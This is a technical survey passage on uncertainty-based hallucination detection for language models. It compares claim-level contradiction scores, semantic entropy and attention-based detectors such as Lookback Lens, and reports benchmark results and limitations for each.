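Multiplying word probabilities across a claim may penalize long claims, because each extra word can only lower the product. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes scores built on sequence likelihood as biased by length. The choice of method made little difference here, since a length-adjusted product and a plain average both scored 0.65.

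In HalluEntity, Yeh and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.57 for CCP, no better than raw probability, and for 16 of the 17 models the best threshold flagged every piece. CCP may have done poorly because, as they describe it, the entailment model compares words together with the preceding context. This sounds like the longer-context version that also did badly in Fadeeva's experiments. Using substitute models could have hurt it too. CCP still did better than raw probability at the top of the ranking, where a user would look first, so the result is not quite as bad as the AUROC suggests.

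### Contradiction without an entailment model

CCP runs an entailment model on up to ten alternatives for every word. In 2024, Fadeeva and colleagues found that this added 8% to the time needed to write and score 100 biographies with Mistral 7B, or 3% with a small entailment model. These figures exclude the time GPT-4 took to split the text into claims. Dentan and colleagues found far higher figures in 2026. On a modern GPU, their versions of CCP took between 40% and 163% as long as writing the answers, and on an ordinary processor the slowest took 37 times as long.

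Dentan and colleagues proposed a faster method, Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC), which replaces the entailment model with word statistics. Tokens that contradict each other can often fill the same gap in a sentence. For example, "699" and "499" both follow "$1," and come before the same sorts of words, whereas "an" and "the" mostly come before different ones. The researchers therefore counted which tokens most often stand directly before or after each token in a large part of Wikipedia. They recommend keeping the three to five most frequent neighbours. The compatibility of two tokens is one minus the share of neighbours they have in common. If each has four neighbours and they share three, their compatibility is 0.25. A token that forms the beginning of another gets a compatibility of 1, because the model may be about to complete the longer word.

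KTC takes the 24 most probable tokens at a position and puts their compatibilities in a matrix *A*. It then computes:

*L* = *D* − *A*

*K* = exp(−τ*L*)

*M* = *P*^½ *K* *P*^½, divided by the sum of its diagonal

KTC = −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of *M*

Here *D* is the diagonal matrix of *A*'s row sums, *P* is the diagonal matrix of the tokens' probabilities, and τ is a setting, usually 0.2 or 0.3. Mathematicians call *K* a heat kernel because it describes how heat would spread in time τ through a network whose links are the compatibilities. The last line is the von Neumann entropy from physics, which applies the usual entropy formula to the eigenvalues of *M* instead of to the probabilities.

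If all 24 tokens contradict one another, no heat spreads, *K* has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and KTC equals the ordinary token entropy. The choice between prices after "$1," is close to this case. If all the tokens are fully compatible, heat spreads evenly, one eigenvalue is close to 1, and KTC is close to zero. The choice between "an" and "the" is close to this second case.

Synonyms can fill the same gap, as contradictory words can, but they score higher on compatibility on average. Dentan and colleagues tested 100 pairs of synonyms, 100 pairs such as "dog" and "animal", and 100 pairs of related but incompatible words. Average compatibility was 0.86, 0.84 and 0.57, and scores varied widely among the incompatible pairs. The last column of the table below shows how compatibility affects the formula's result, with τ = 0.3, in an invented case where all 24 tokens have the stated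 compatibility with each other and two of them share practically all the probability equally. The ordinary entropy would be 0.69 nats in every row.

| Type of word | Average compatibility | KTC in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| European countries | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Animals | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Synonyms | 0.86 | 0.11 |

Uncertainty over a month keeps nearly all of its entropy, as it should. Uncertainty between two animals loses almost all of it, as if "cat" and "dog" were synonyms. The ten categories of incompatible words also contained no opposites. "Rose", "fell" and "increased" all come before "by" and "to", so neighbour counts may not show that "increased" is a synonym for "rose" in the revenue sentence while "fell" contradicts it.

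The main test used 9,359 claims by 16 models in English, French, German and Spanish, with human labels for factual correctness. The answers came from two benchmarks, including *MUCH* (2025), which supplies the models' token scores and a fast program for splitting answers into claims. Dentan and colleagues ranked the claims from most to least uncertain and measured average precision down to the point where the list contained a fifth of the false claims. KTC scored 78% and CCP scored 69%. This part of the ranking matters most to users who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

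That advantage needs qualification. Plain token entropy reached 70%, slightly better than CCP. Over the full ranking, CCP had the highest AUROC (0.69), followed by KTC (0.68) and entropy (0.67). The researchers also chose KTC's settings using the same claims, although they reported its rivals at their best settings too. On 19,884 further claims, KTC and CCP both had an average precision of 94% at the top of the ranking, against 89% for entropy. A program labelled those claims, so small differences between these scores mean little.

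Most of KTC's performance comes from the ordinary probabilities. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the probabilities alone scored 0.45, the compatibilities alone scored 0.40, and the two together scored 0.48. Removing the wording helps, but less than the contrast between "$1,699" and "an" might suggest. The strongest practical argument for KTC is that it added under 6% to the writing time without a GPU.

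The two studies differ on whether CCP works with a small entailment model. Fadeeva and colleagues found that a model with 22 million parameters worked as well as one with 350 million. In the tests by Dentan and colleagues, a small model lowered CCP's AUROC from nearly 0.7 to about 0.57, and they concluded that CCP needs a strong entailment model. But judging by its name, their small model is binary and distinguishes only entailment from everything else. CCP has to tell contradiction from neutrality, so the lack of that distinction may have lowered the AUROC more than the model's size did.

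### The first word of a hallucinated passage

A single doubtful word can give a claim a high score, because CCP multiplies over all the claim's words. This matters because entropy picks out little more than the first token of a hallucinated passage, as Snel and Oh found. The median passage had six to eight tokens, depending on the model, so entropy missed most hallucinated tokens. This held whether the passage was the first, second or a later one in its answer. None of the other probability-based measures they tried worked at every token position either.

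The likely reason is that once a model has written "driven by", some cause has to follow, and a common one will have a high probability. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, studied RAGTruth, the same collection of annotated answers, and found that hallucinated words come in runs. The next word was hallucinated 90% of the time after a hallucinated word, and 0.6% of the time after one that wasn't. Across 1,136 hallucinated passages, average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 nats at the first word.

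These entropies came from TinyLlama, a small model that had not written any of the answers, so they also reflect how different writers phrase things. Itkin compared hallucinated and sound text written for the same query. Entropy was 0.295 nats higher in the hallucinated text when different models had written the two texts, but only 0.090 nats higher when the same model had written both. In this comparison, about 70% of the apparent signal was associated with which model was writing. The same-model comparison covered only 69 queries, but the warning applies to any test that mixes several models' answers, because a detector can do well by recognising the style of a model that hallucinates often.

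Used alone as a detector, TinyLlama's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55. Itkin combined it with 32 other measurements for each word, including whether the word appears in the source and whether an entailment model classifies the sentence as contradicted by the source. The table shows how performance changed as the detector gained access to neighbouring words.

| Detector using all 33 measurements | AUROC |
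|---|---|
| Linear formula, one word at a time | 0.730 |
| Neural network, one word at a time | 0.765 |
| Sequence network, words in shuffled order | 0.791 |
| Sequence network, words in their real order | 0.840 |

Keeping the words in their real order lets the network carry evidence from the start of a passage to later words with a weaker signal. The network also reads backwards from the end of the answer, so the full version cannot run until the answer is finished. A version that only read forwards scored 0.802.

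Probabilities contributed little to this result. With only the 20 text measurements, such as overlap with the source, the sequence network scored an AUROC of 0.832 in one run, and adding the entailment and TinyLlama measurements raised it to 0.845. Despite an AUROC of about 0.84, the network's flags were unreliable at the standard threshold, where only about 16% of the flagged words were hallucinated. Fewer than 6% of all words in RAGTruth are hallucinated.

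### No comparison with the source

CCP and KTC do not compare the answer with a source. Their main tests used questions without a source document and labels for factual correctness. Dentan and colleagues state that they leave faithfulness aside. When applied to a summary, either score can flag content that the source supports or miss content that it doesn't.

In the revenue sentence, "12" has a CCP of 0.44, by far the lowest of any word, so a detector would flag it first, even though the source gives exactly that figure. "Exports" is unsupported but has a probability of 0.95. Its CCP is 0.95 if the entailment model judges that the one alternative contradicts it, and 1 if the verdict is neutral. If all the candidate tokens are equally compatible with one another, its KTC is at most the ordinary entropy of 0.2 nats, and "exports" would pass both tests.

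The source does affect these scores indirectly, because it is in the prompt. A model that copies figures well will usually give "12" a much higher probability than 0.40. But if the source had named exports as the cause of the growth, the model might have given the word the same probability of 0.95, so both scores could have been the same whether the claim was supported or invented.

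## What does comparing several sampled answers show?

CCP and KTC evaluate a word by the alternatives the model had at that position. Another approach is to sample several complete answers to the same question and compare their claims, so that differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. This approach treats "exports" and "acquisitions" as different answers even though they don't contradict each other, a case that CCP can miss.

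### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the meanings a model might express in answer to a question, and the software estimates it as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, usually ten.
2. Take the answers in turn and compare each with one member of every existing group. If an entailment model finds that the two answers imply each other, put the new answer in that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
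3. Estimate each group's probability and calculate the entropy over the groups.

The entailment model takes each answer together with the question as input, because an answer such as "12%" is not a statement by itself. As an answer to "By how much did revenue rise?", it means "Revenue rose by 12%".

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the group probabilities in two ways. One adds up the model's length-adjusted probabilities for the answers in each group, then rescales the totals so that they sum to one. The other, called discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each group, so it also works when a provider does not reveal probabilities. The two performed about equally well.

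The table applies the discrete version to invented samples. The source is still "Revenue climbed 12% to £4.6 million in 2025". The question in the first two rows is how much revenue rose, and in the last row it is what drove the growth.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over exact wordings | Semantic entropy | Supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12%" (5), "It rose by 12%" (3), "Revenue was up 12%" (2) | 1.03 nats | 0 | All ten |
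| "12%" (5), "15%" (3), "9%" (2) | 1.03 nats | 1.03 nats | The five that give 12% |
| "It was driven by exports" (10) | 0 | 0 | None |

The wordings and the figures both split 5/3/2, so they have the same ordinary entropy: −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats. Grouping by meaning reduces the entropy of the wordings to zero but leaves the entropy of the figures unchanged. However, the unsupported claim about exports gets the best possible score because the model repeats it every time.

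Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question, so the conflicting answers "12%" and "15%" both get 1.03 nats. The score shows that the figure is doubtful, but not which figure the source supports.

### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, which are old and weak by current standards. They used about 8,000 questions each from CoQA, where the model answers from a passage, and TriviaQA, where it relies on what it learned in training. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. With the largest model, semantic entropy identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 on CoQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA. Simply counting the groups gave 0.66 and 0.79. A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best, since lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

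Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning another random draw could have produced a different answer. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes an incorrect one. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true.

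These labels record whether an answer is factually correct. Some datasets supply passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because the models made too few errors with them. Their main result therefore does not show how well semantic entropy detects departures from a source.

CoQA comes closer to such a test, because its answers rest on the passage and a wrong answer is usually an unsupported one. The ten samples formed 1.27 groups on average when the model's answer was correct and 1.77 when it was wrong. An average of 1.77 means that at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions had all ten samples in a single group. For those questions, the samples did not disagree in meaning, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

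### Grouping errors

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the grouping step can make a model look less certain than it is by splitting answers that mean the same thing, or hide real disagreement by merging answers that differ. Both errors are fairly rare when answers are short. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The 2026 paper cites an accuracy of about 94% for grouping by a language model on short factual questions, where the most common error was putting long-winded refusals in separate groups.

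Answers that partly overlap cause more trouble. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when BSkyB's digital service launched, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation, while entropy without grouping got this case right.

Partial overlap is normal in longer texts. Suppose ten summaries of a company report each contain five supported claims, but no two contain the same five. No summary implies another, so each forms its own group. Semantic entropy is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, even though every claim is supported.

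Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by scoring one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-documented people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim could answer and answered each three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim included among the answers. This score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

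In this version, GPT-4 often declined to answer. Identical refusals would have formed a single group with zero entropy, so the researchers assigned maximum uncertainty when more than half of the answers were refusals. They also relaxed the grouping rule so that two answers matched if either implied the other and neither contradicted the other. The relaxed rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it would also group "exports" with "exports and lower costs", even though the extra cause might be unsupported. The main source of error was the question-writing step, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

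For very short answers, grouping with an entailment model may work worse than exact matching. *Anchor and Check* (2026) grouped answers to TriviaQA and another set of short questions by exact match, after standardizing the text, and then again with a small entailment model. With the entailment model, the AUROC of every agreement-based method was 0.011 to 0.026 lower. In a sample of 200 pairs that the model had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. This is consistent with the gains that Farquhar and colleagues found, because they used full sentences, which can be reworded in many more ways than a name or a date.

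Researchers are still trying to improve this step. Instead of using entailment, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) converts each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose embeddings are close together. This change may bring little improvement. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groups produced by an embedding method, an entailment model and a general language model with groups made by people. All scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, and none was consistently best.

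### Reducing the number of samples

Writing ten extra answers for every question takes a lot of compute, but using fewer makes the estimate crude. Two samples either agree or disagree, so discrete semantic entropy can only be 0 or 0.69 nats. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) replaced the count with a Bayesian estimate. They used 200 training prompts to form an initial assumption about how many different meanings the answers to a question tend to have. The method updates this assumption with each sample.

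The estimate also uses the model's probabilities. A meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of its distinct wordings sampled so far. If the model gave the exact answer "12%" a probability of 0.97, all other meanings can share at most 0.03, so even one sample can show that the entropy is low. The software calculates how uncertain its estimate is and keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples.

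The Bayesian estimate from Ciosek and colleagues reached the same AUROC as Farquhar's method with 59% as many samples on average. The advantage was largest with very few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate had an AUROC of 0.737 with two samples per question, compared with 0.670 for the discrete version. With five samples, the AUROCs were 0.763 and 0.734.

Kossen and colleagues avoided repeated sampling at the time of use. At each token, every layer of a model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that it passes to the next layer. The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict this label from the hidden state in a single answer. Training the probe requires no information about which answers are correct.

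The probes detected high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did almost as well with the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, so a system could use them to decline a question without generating an answer. Kossen and colleagues also compared them with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well on familiar types of question, but on new datasets the entropy probes were better by 0.02 to 0.11, though still worse than full sampling. The entropy probes also share the main weakness of semantic entropy, because ten identical wrong answers produce a training example labelled "low entropy".

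### When all the samples agree

Unanimous answers are more common in models tuned to be assistants. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. All ten sampled answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one, and the average number of groups per question dropped from 9.26 to 3.58. The study grouped answers by shared word pairs instead of entailment, so part of this drop reflects more uniform wording, and the base model probably expressed far fewer than nine meanings per question.

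Sampled answers that all agree are often wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and on a set of factual questions in Chinese. When all the samples for a question had the same meaning, the answer was wrong 14% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so it separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

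Ma and colleagues looked for further information in logits, the scores that the model computes before softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as two tokens with logits of 4 and 2. The researchers argue that the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, matters because logits tend to be higher for material that resembles the training data. To calculate their score, semantic energy, they average the logits of the tokens in each answer and reverse the sign, then add up the results for all the answers in a group and divide by the total number of samples. Low energy indicates confidence.

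| Model and questions | Wrong among unanimous answers | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic energy, all questions | Semantic energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 44% | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE, Chinese | 23% | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

The last three columns are AUROCs. Semantic energy did better than semantic entropy in every case, but it still ranked unanimous answers poorly. Its theoretical basis is also weak. Ma and colleagues accept that the usual training objective does not fix the size of the logits, so any link with confidence is a by-product of how developers initialize and regularize the model.

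Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tried to make the models themselves less repetitive. In a pilot study, Llama 3 8B had given the same response ten times for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. One remedy trained a model on several wordings of the correct answer to each question. The other used preference training to reward varied lists of equivalent answers over repetitive ones. They hoped that a model's answers would then differ only in wording when the model could answer the question, and also in meaning when it couldn't.

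Training on varied wordings had roughly this effect. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed. The share of wrong answers that also passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

The varied wordings do not explain all of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, fine-tuning on varied wordings raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.805, but ordinary fine-tuning also raised it to 0.803. Training on varied wordings cut Llama 3's accuracy on TriviaQA from 69% to 61%. Preference training is more promising for that model because it raised the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816 and left accuracy at 69%.

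### Deciding when to answer

Systems often use these scores for selective prediction, answering when uncertainty is low and declining otherwise. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of trivia and medical questions. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a classifier trained on hidden states from answers labelled right or wrong. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

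| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

Semantic entropy ranks answers well here, but all questions with zero entropy are tied, so any threshold accepts all of them or none. If a fifth of the unanimous answers are wrong, a system that answers only when the samples agree is still wrong 20% of the time, and a looser threshold will usually raise that rate. Ma's figures likewise imply that Qwen3-8B would be wrong on 44% of the Chinese questions it answered, even if it declined every question on which its samples disagreed.

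Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy, Kossen's probes and a score based on token probabilities on Ministral 8B's answers to biomedical questions. None of the three could bring the error rate down to 15% without leaving nearly all the questions unanswered. When the researchers chose a threshold to meet a strict error-rate target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above the target.

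Adding the correctness probe to each entropy score lowered this floor and generally improved the results. The exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest dataset, where adding the probe did not reliably help the system meet its targets. The probe also requires labelled answers, and Kossen's results suggest that such probes become less accurate on unfamiliar types of question. All the questions in the study had short answers, so the size of the problem in summaries is unknown.

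### Stability and support

Farquhar stated the main limitation when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Semantic entropy measures how stable a claim is when the model answers again. Like CCP and KTC, it does not compare the claim with the source. Samples may agree because the source states the answer, because the model memorized it in training, or because a phrase is so common that the model nearly always produces it. They may also agree because the model misreads the source in the same way each time, in which case every sample contradicts the source.

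Disagreement is also ambiguous, because the samples may give different correct answers to the same question. Li and colleagues saw this on NQ-Open, where correct but different answers formed separate groups and raised the entropy.

Stability is a good guide to support if the model relies on the source when it contains the answer, and if the model's answers vary when it does not. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the passages that accompany TriviaQA questions, which make the answers easy to find, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Agreement and support increased together in this experiment, which is evidence that the first condition can hold.

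The second condition is more likely to hold for arbitrary details. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B about the function of an obscure protein, stard10, it described a different function in each sample they show. An invented invoice number or date of birth should vary in the same way, because training doesn't favor any particular one. But explanations such as "driven by exports" are plausible for almost any company, and a model may give the same one every time. Low semantic entropy is therefore better evidence of support for an unusual name or number than for a conventional explanation.

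## Does attention to the source reveal unsupported content?

CCP, KTC and semantic entropy measure how certain or stable an answer is, not whether the model used the source to produce it. Attention weights might show this more directly. When a model writes "12" in the revenue sentence, some attention heads should put much of their weight on the "12" in the source. When it writes "exports", which has no match in the source, those heads may put more weight on "driven by", which the model has just written. A fall in attention to the source could then reveal an unsupported claim even if the model gave it a probability of 0.95.

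### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a well-known detector on this idea. For each attention head, it compares the average attention weight per source token with the average per generated token:

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(generated))

The ratio is 0.5 when the average source token gets as much weight as the average generated token. It approaches 1 when nearly all the weight is on the source. The detector uses the ratios as follows:

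1. For every token in the answer, calculate the ratio in every head. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model in the main experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives a list of 1,024 ratios per token.
2. Average the lists over the span of text to be judged, keeping the heads separate.
3. Put the 1,024 averages, *v*, into a logistic regression. This multiplies each average by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability that the span is supported: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*v* + *b*)).

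To train the weights, the researchers had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked every passage that the source did not support. These labels record faithfulness to the source, unlike the labels in the main tests of CCP and semantic entropy. GPT-4o found no unsupported passages in 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers. People agreed with its verdict on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers, but they saw the verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement.

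When trained and tested on the same task, the detector had an AUROC of 0.912 for answers and 0.888 for summaries. The next table shows its results on a harder test, where the researchers trained it on one task and tested it on the other. "Marked spans" are passages whose boundaries came from GPT-4o's labels. In practice nobody knows these boundaries in advance, so the researchers also tested every run of eight tokens, counting a run as hallucinated if any part of it was.

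| Detector | Marked spans, summaries | Marked spans, answers | Eight-token windows, summaries | Eight-token windows, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Classifier on hidden states (layer 28) | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Ready-made entailment model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

On marked spans, the lookback ratios did about as well as the model's hidden states. On windows, the setting closest to real use, they did better than both alternatives, but their score of 0.66 is still weak.

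Chuang and colleagues also used their detector, Lookback Lens, to steer the model's writing. The software sampled eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one the detector rated most likely to be supported, and repeated this until the answer was complete. On XSum, a set of news articles that the detector had not seen in training, the share of summaries GPT-4o accepted rose from 49.0% with greedy decoding to 58.6%. Choosing among eight continuations with the hidden-state classifier left the share at 47.5% to 48.9%, so the extra sampling does not explain the gain. An entailment model trained on about 731,000 examples did as well as Lookback Lens, at 59.0%.

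These figures are mainly of historical interest, since they come from a 2023 model that made mistakes in half of its summaries. A finding about individual heads is of more lasting interest. Spans were more likely to be supported when some heads attended more to the source, and when others attended more to the generated tokens. The researchers suggest that the second kind of head keeps the answer consistent with itself. A detector trained on answers and tested on summaries had an AUROC of 0.754 with the 100 strongest heads of the first kind, 0.744 with the 100 strongest of the second kind, and 0.828 with the 100 strongest of either kind. Whether low attention to the source is a sign of unsupported content therefore depends on the head.

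### The effect of length

The lookback ratio averages attention per token so that a long source does not outweigh a short answer merely by having more tokens. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) does this for the same reason when comparing images with text. The correction works for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, because the ratio is then always 0.5. But if a head divides its attention between source and answer in fixed proportions, the ratio still changes with their relative lengths.

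Suppose a head always puts 60% of its attention on a 400-token source and 40% on the generated tokens. After 20 generated tokens, the average source token gets 0.6/400 = 0.0015 and the average generated token gets 0.4/20 = 0.02, so the ratio of the source average to the sum of the two averages is 0.07. After 200 generated tokens, the average generated token gets only 0.002, and the ratio rises to 0.43 even though the head still divides its attention 60/40.

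| Generated tokens | Ratio if 60% of attention is on the source | Share of attention on the source if attention is even | Ratio if attention is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 67% | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.50 |

In general, if *s* is the share of attention on the source, *N* the number of source tokens and *m* the number of generated tokens, then

ratio / (1 − ratio) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *m* / *N*

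Doubling the length of the source therefore has the same effect as halving the length of the answer. A classifier trained on short sources may make errors on long ones, even if the model uses both the same way.

Span length could also have helped the detector in the original experiments. Chuang and colleagues took their supported spans from the text before the first hallucinated passage, the text after the last one, and whole answers that had no hallucinations. These spans probably differ from hallucinated passages in length and position, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise a span's position in the answer. Testing a detector that is given only a span's position would show how much this contributes.

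*AggTruth* (2025) points out that Lookback Lens counts the entire prompt as the source, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's question, and may therefore be sensitive to changes in the input. An attention head that puts most of its weight on the instructions would appear to rely on the document.

### Falling attention to images

Models that describe pictures convert the image into tokens, which serve as the source. In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the visual attention ratio, the share of a head's attention that goes to the image tokens, while several models wrote long descriptions of photographs. The ratio, averaged over each model's layers, fell in all the models as the description grew.

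The researchers then marked objects that the models mentioned but that were not in the photographs. These hallucinated words clustered late in the descriptions and were markedly more common among the 30% of words with the lowest attention ratios. A natural explanation is that the models gradually stop using the image and instead mention objects that usually appear in such scenes.

The table above gives a reason for caution. A head that spreads its attention evenly will put a smaller share on the source as the answer gets longer, because its attention is divided among more tokens. Its visual attention ratio can therefore fall while its lookback ratio stays constant. Hallucinated words may also come late for other reasons, for example because the model has already described the obvious objects. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare real and hallucinated words at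 the same position in the answer.

Where the attention goes within the image may be more informative. LLaVA-1.5's attention was concentrated on the computer in a photograph when it correctly wrote "computer", but scattered across the picture when it invented a "potted plant". Li, Liu and colleagues measured this spread by calculating entropy over image patches instead of possible next words, and found that it was significantly higher on average for hallucinated words. This measure depends less on the image's total attention, but still partly depends on it because they did not rescale the image weights to add up to one before calculating the entropy.

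### Later tests of Lookback Lens

In 2025, Lookback Lens did far worse on RAGTruth, the collection of annotated answers that Itkin also used. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, tried to identify every hallucinated token in it. Their own detector ignores attention to the source and uses three measurements of attention within the answer:

- how much attention a token receives from later tokens, with a correction for position;
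- how evenly that attention is spread over the later tokens;
- how widely the token's own attention is spread.

A small neural network takes these measurements for every head as input and labels the tokens, accounting for neighbouring labels. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1 that is low if either is low. The attention weights came from Llama 3 8B.

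| Detector | Question answering | Text from data records | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within the answer | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to find hallucinations | 0.597 | 0.504 | 0.416 |
| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 0.205 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Lookback Lens, single tokens | 0.132 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In one example, a news article reports that American national parks will be free on a Saturday and Sunday during a week of events from April 18 to 26. The summary says they are free "on April 18-19 and 25-26", which adds a second weekend. The new detector flagged all of the quoted phrase except "on", while the fine-tuned model flagged nothing.

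Ogasa and Arase explain the failure of Lookback Lens in two ways. Hallucinated tokens are rare, and the classifier had learned to label almost everything as supported. It also seemed to perform poorly on long inputs, and the sources for summaries and data records averaged over 700 tokens, compared with 400 for question answering. The first explanation means that the scores partly reflect a badly placed threshold. On question answering, Lookback Lens with eight-token windows had higher precision than the new detector (54% compared with 48%) but found only 13% of the hallucinated tokens. An F1 of zero means that the classifier flagged nothing correctly at its standard threshold, but the ratios could still contain information, which a measure of ranking such as the AUROC would test.

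The test also differed from the original in a way that may have hurt Lookback Lens. Llama 3 8B read the answers but had not written any of them, because some came from commercial models such as GPT-4, whose attention weights outsiders cannot see. Chuang and colleagues had argued that attention is more informative when it comes from the model that wrote the text. This is plausible, because another model's attention cannot show where the writing model got a word. However, the new detector worked reasonably well under the same conditions, so another model's attention is clearly of some use.

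### Models the detector has not seen

A detector trained on one model's attention heads will not automatically work on another's, because a head's number has no fixed meaning. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their parameters, leaves the model's output unchanged. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B described a restaurant from a data record. Both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although it is closed on Mondays. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, but when their lookback ratios for "Sunday" were compared head by head, the correlation was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30 had nearly the highest possible value in Llama and nearly the lowest in Mistral.

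Chuang and colleagues tested transfer between two closely related models. They used linear regression to predict the 7B model's lookback ratios from those of Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 attention heads, and then applied the 7B detector without retraining it. On marked spans from the other task, this gave AUROCs of 0.735 and 0.782, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for a detector trained on the 13B model itself. Because the two models are so similar, these results are little evidence of how well a detector would transfer to a different model family.

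LEMON is a neural network whose output does not depend on how the heads within a layer are numbered. It represents tokens as points in a graph, linked by attention weights, and also uses the probability the model gave each token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on answers from five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each of the six served once as the test model. The table shows average AUROCs for detecting hallucinated tokens on the three RAGTruth tasks.

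| Detector, tested on an unseen model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens after matching similar heads | 0.571 |
| Token probability | 0.598 |
| LEMON with probabilities but no attention links | 0.645 |
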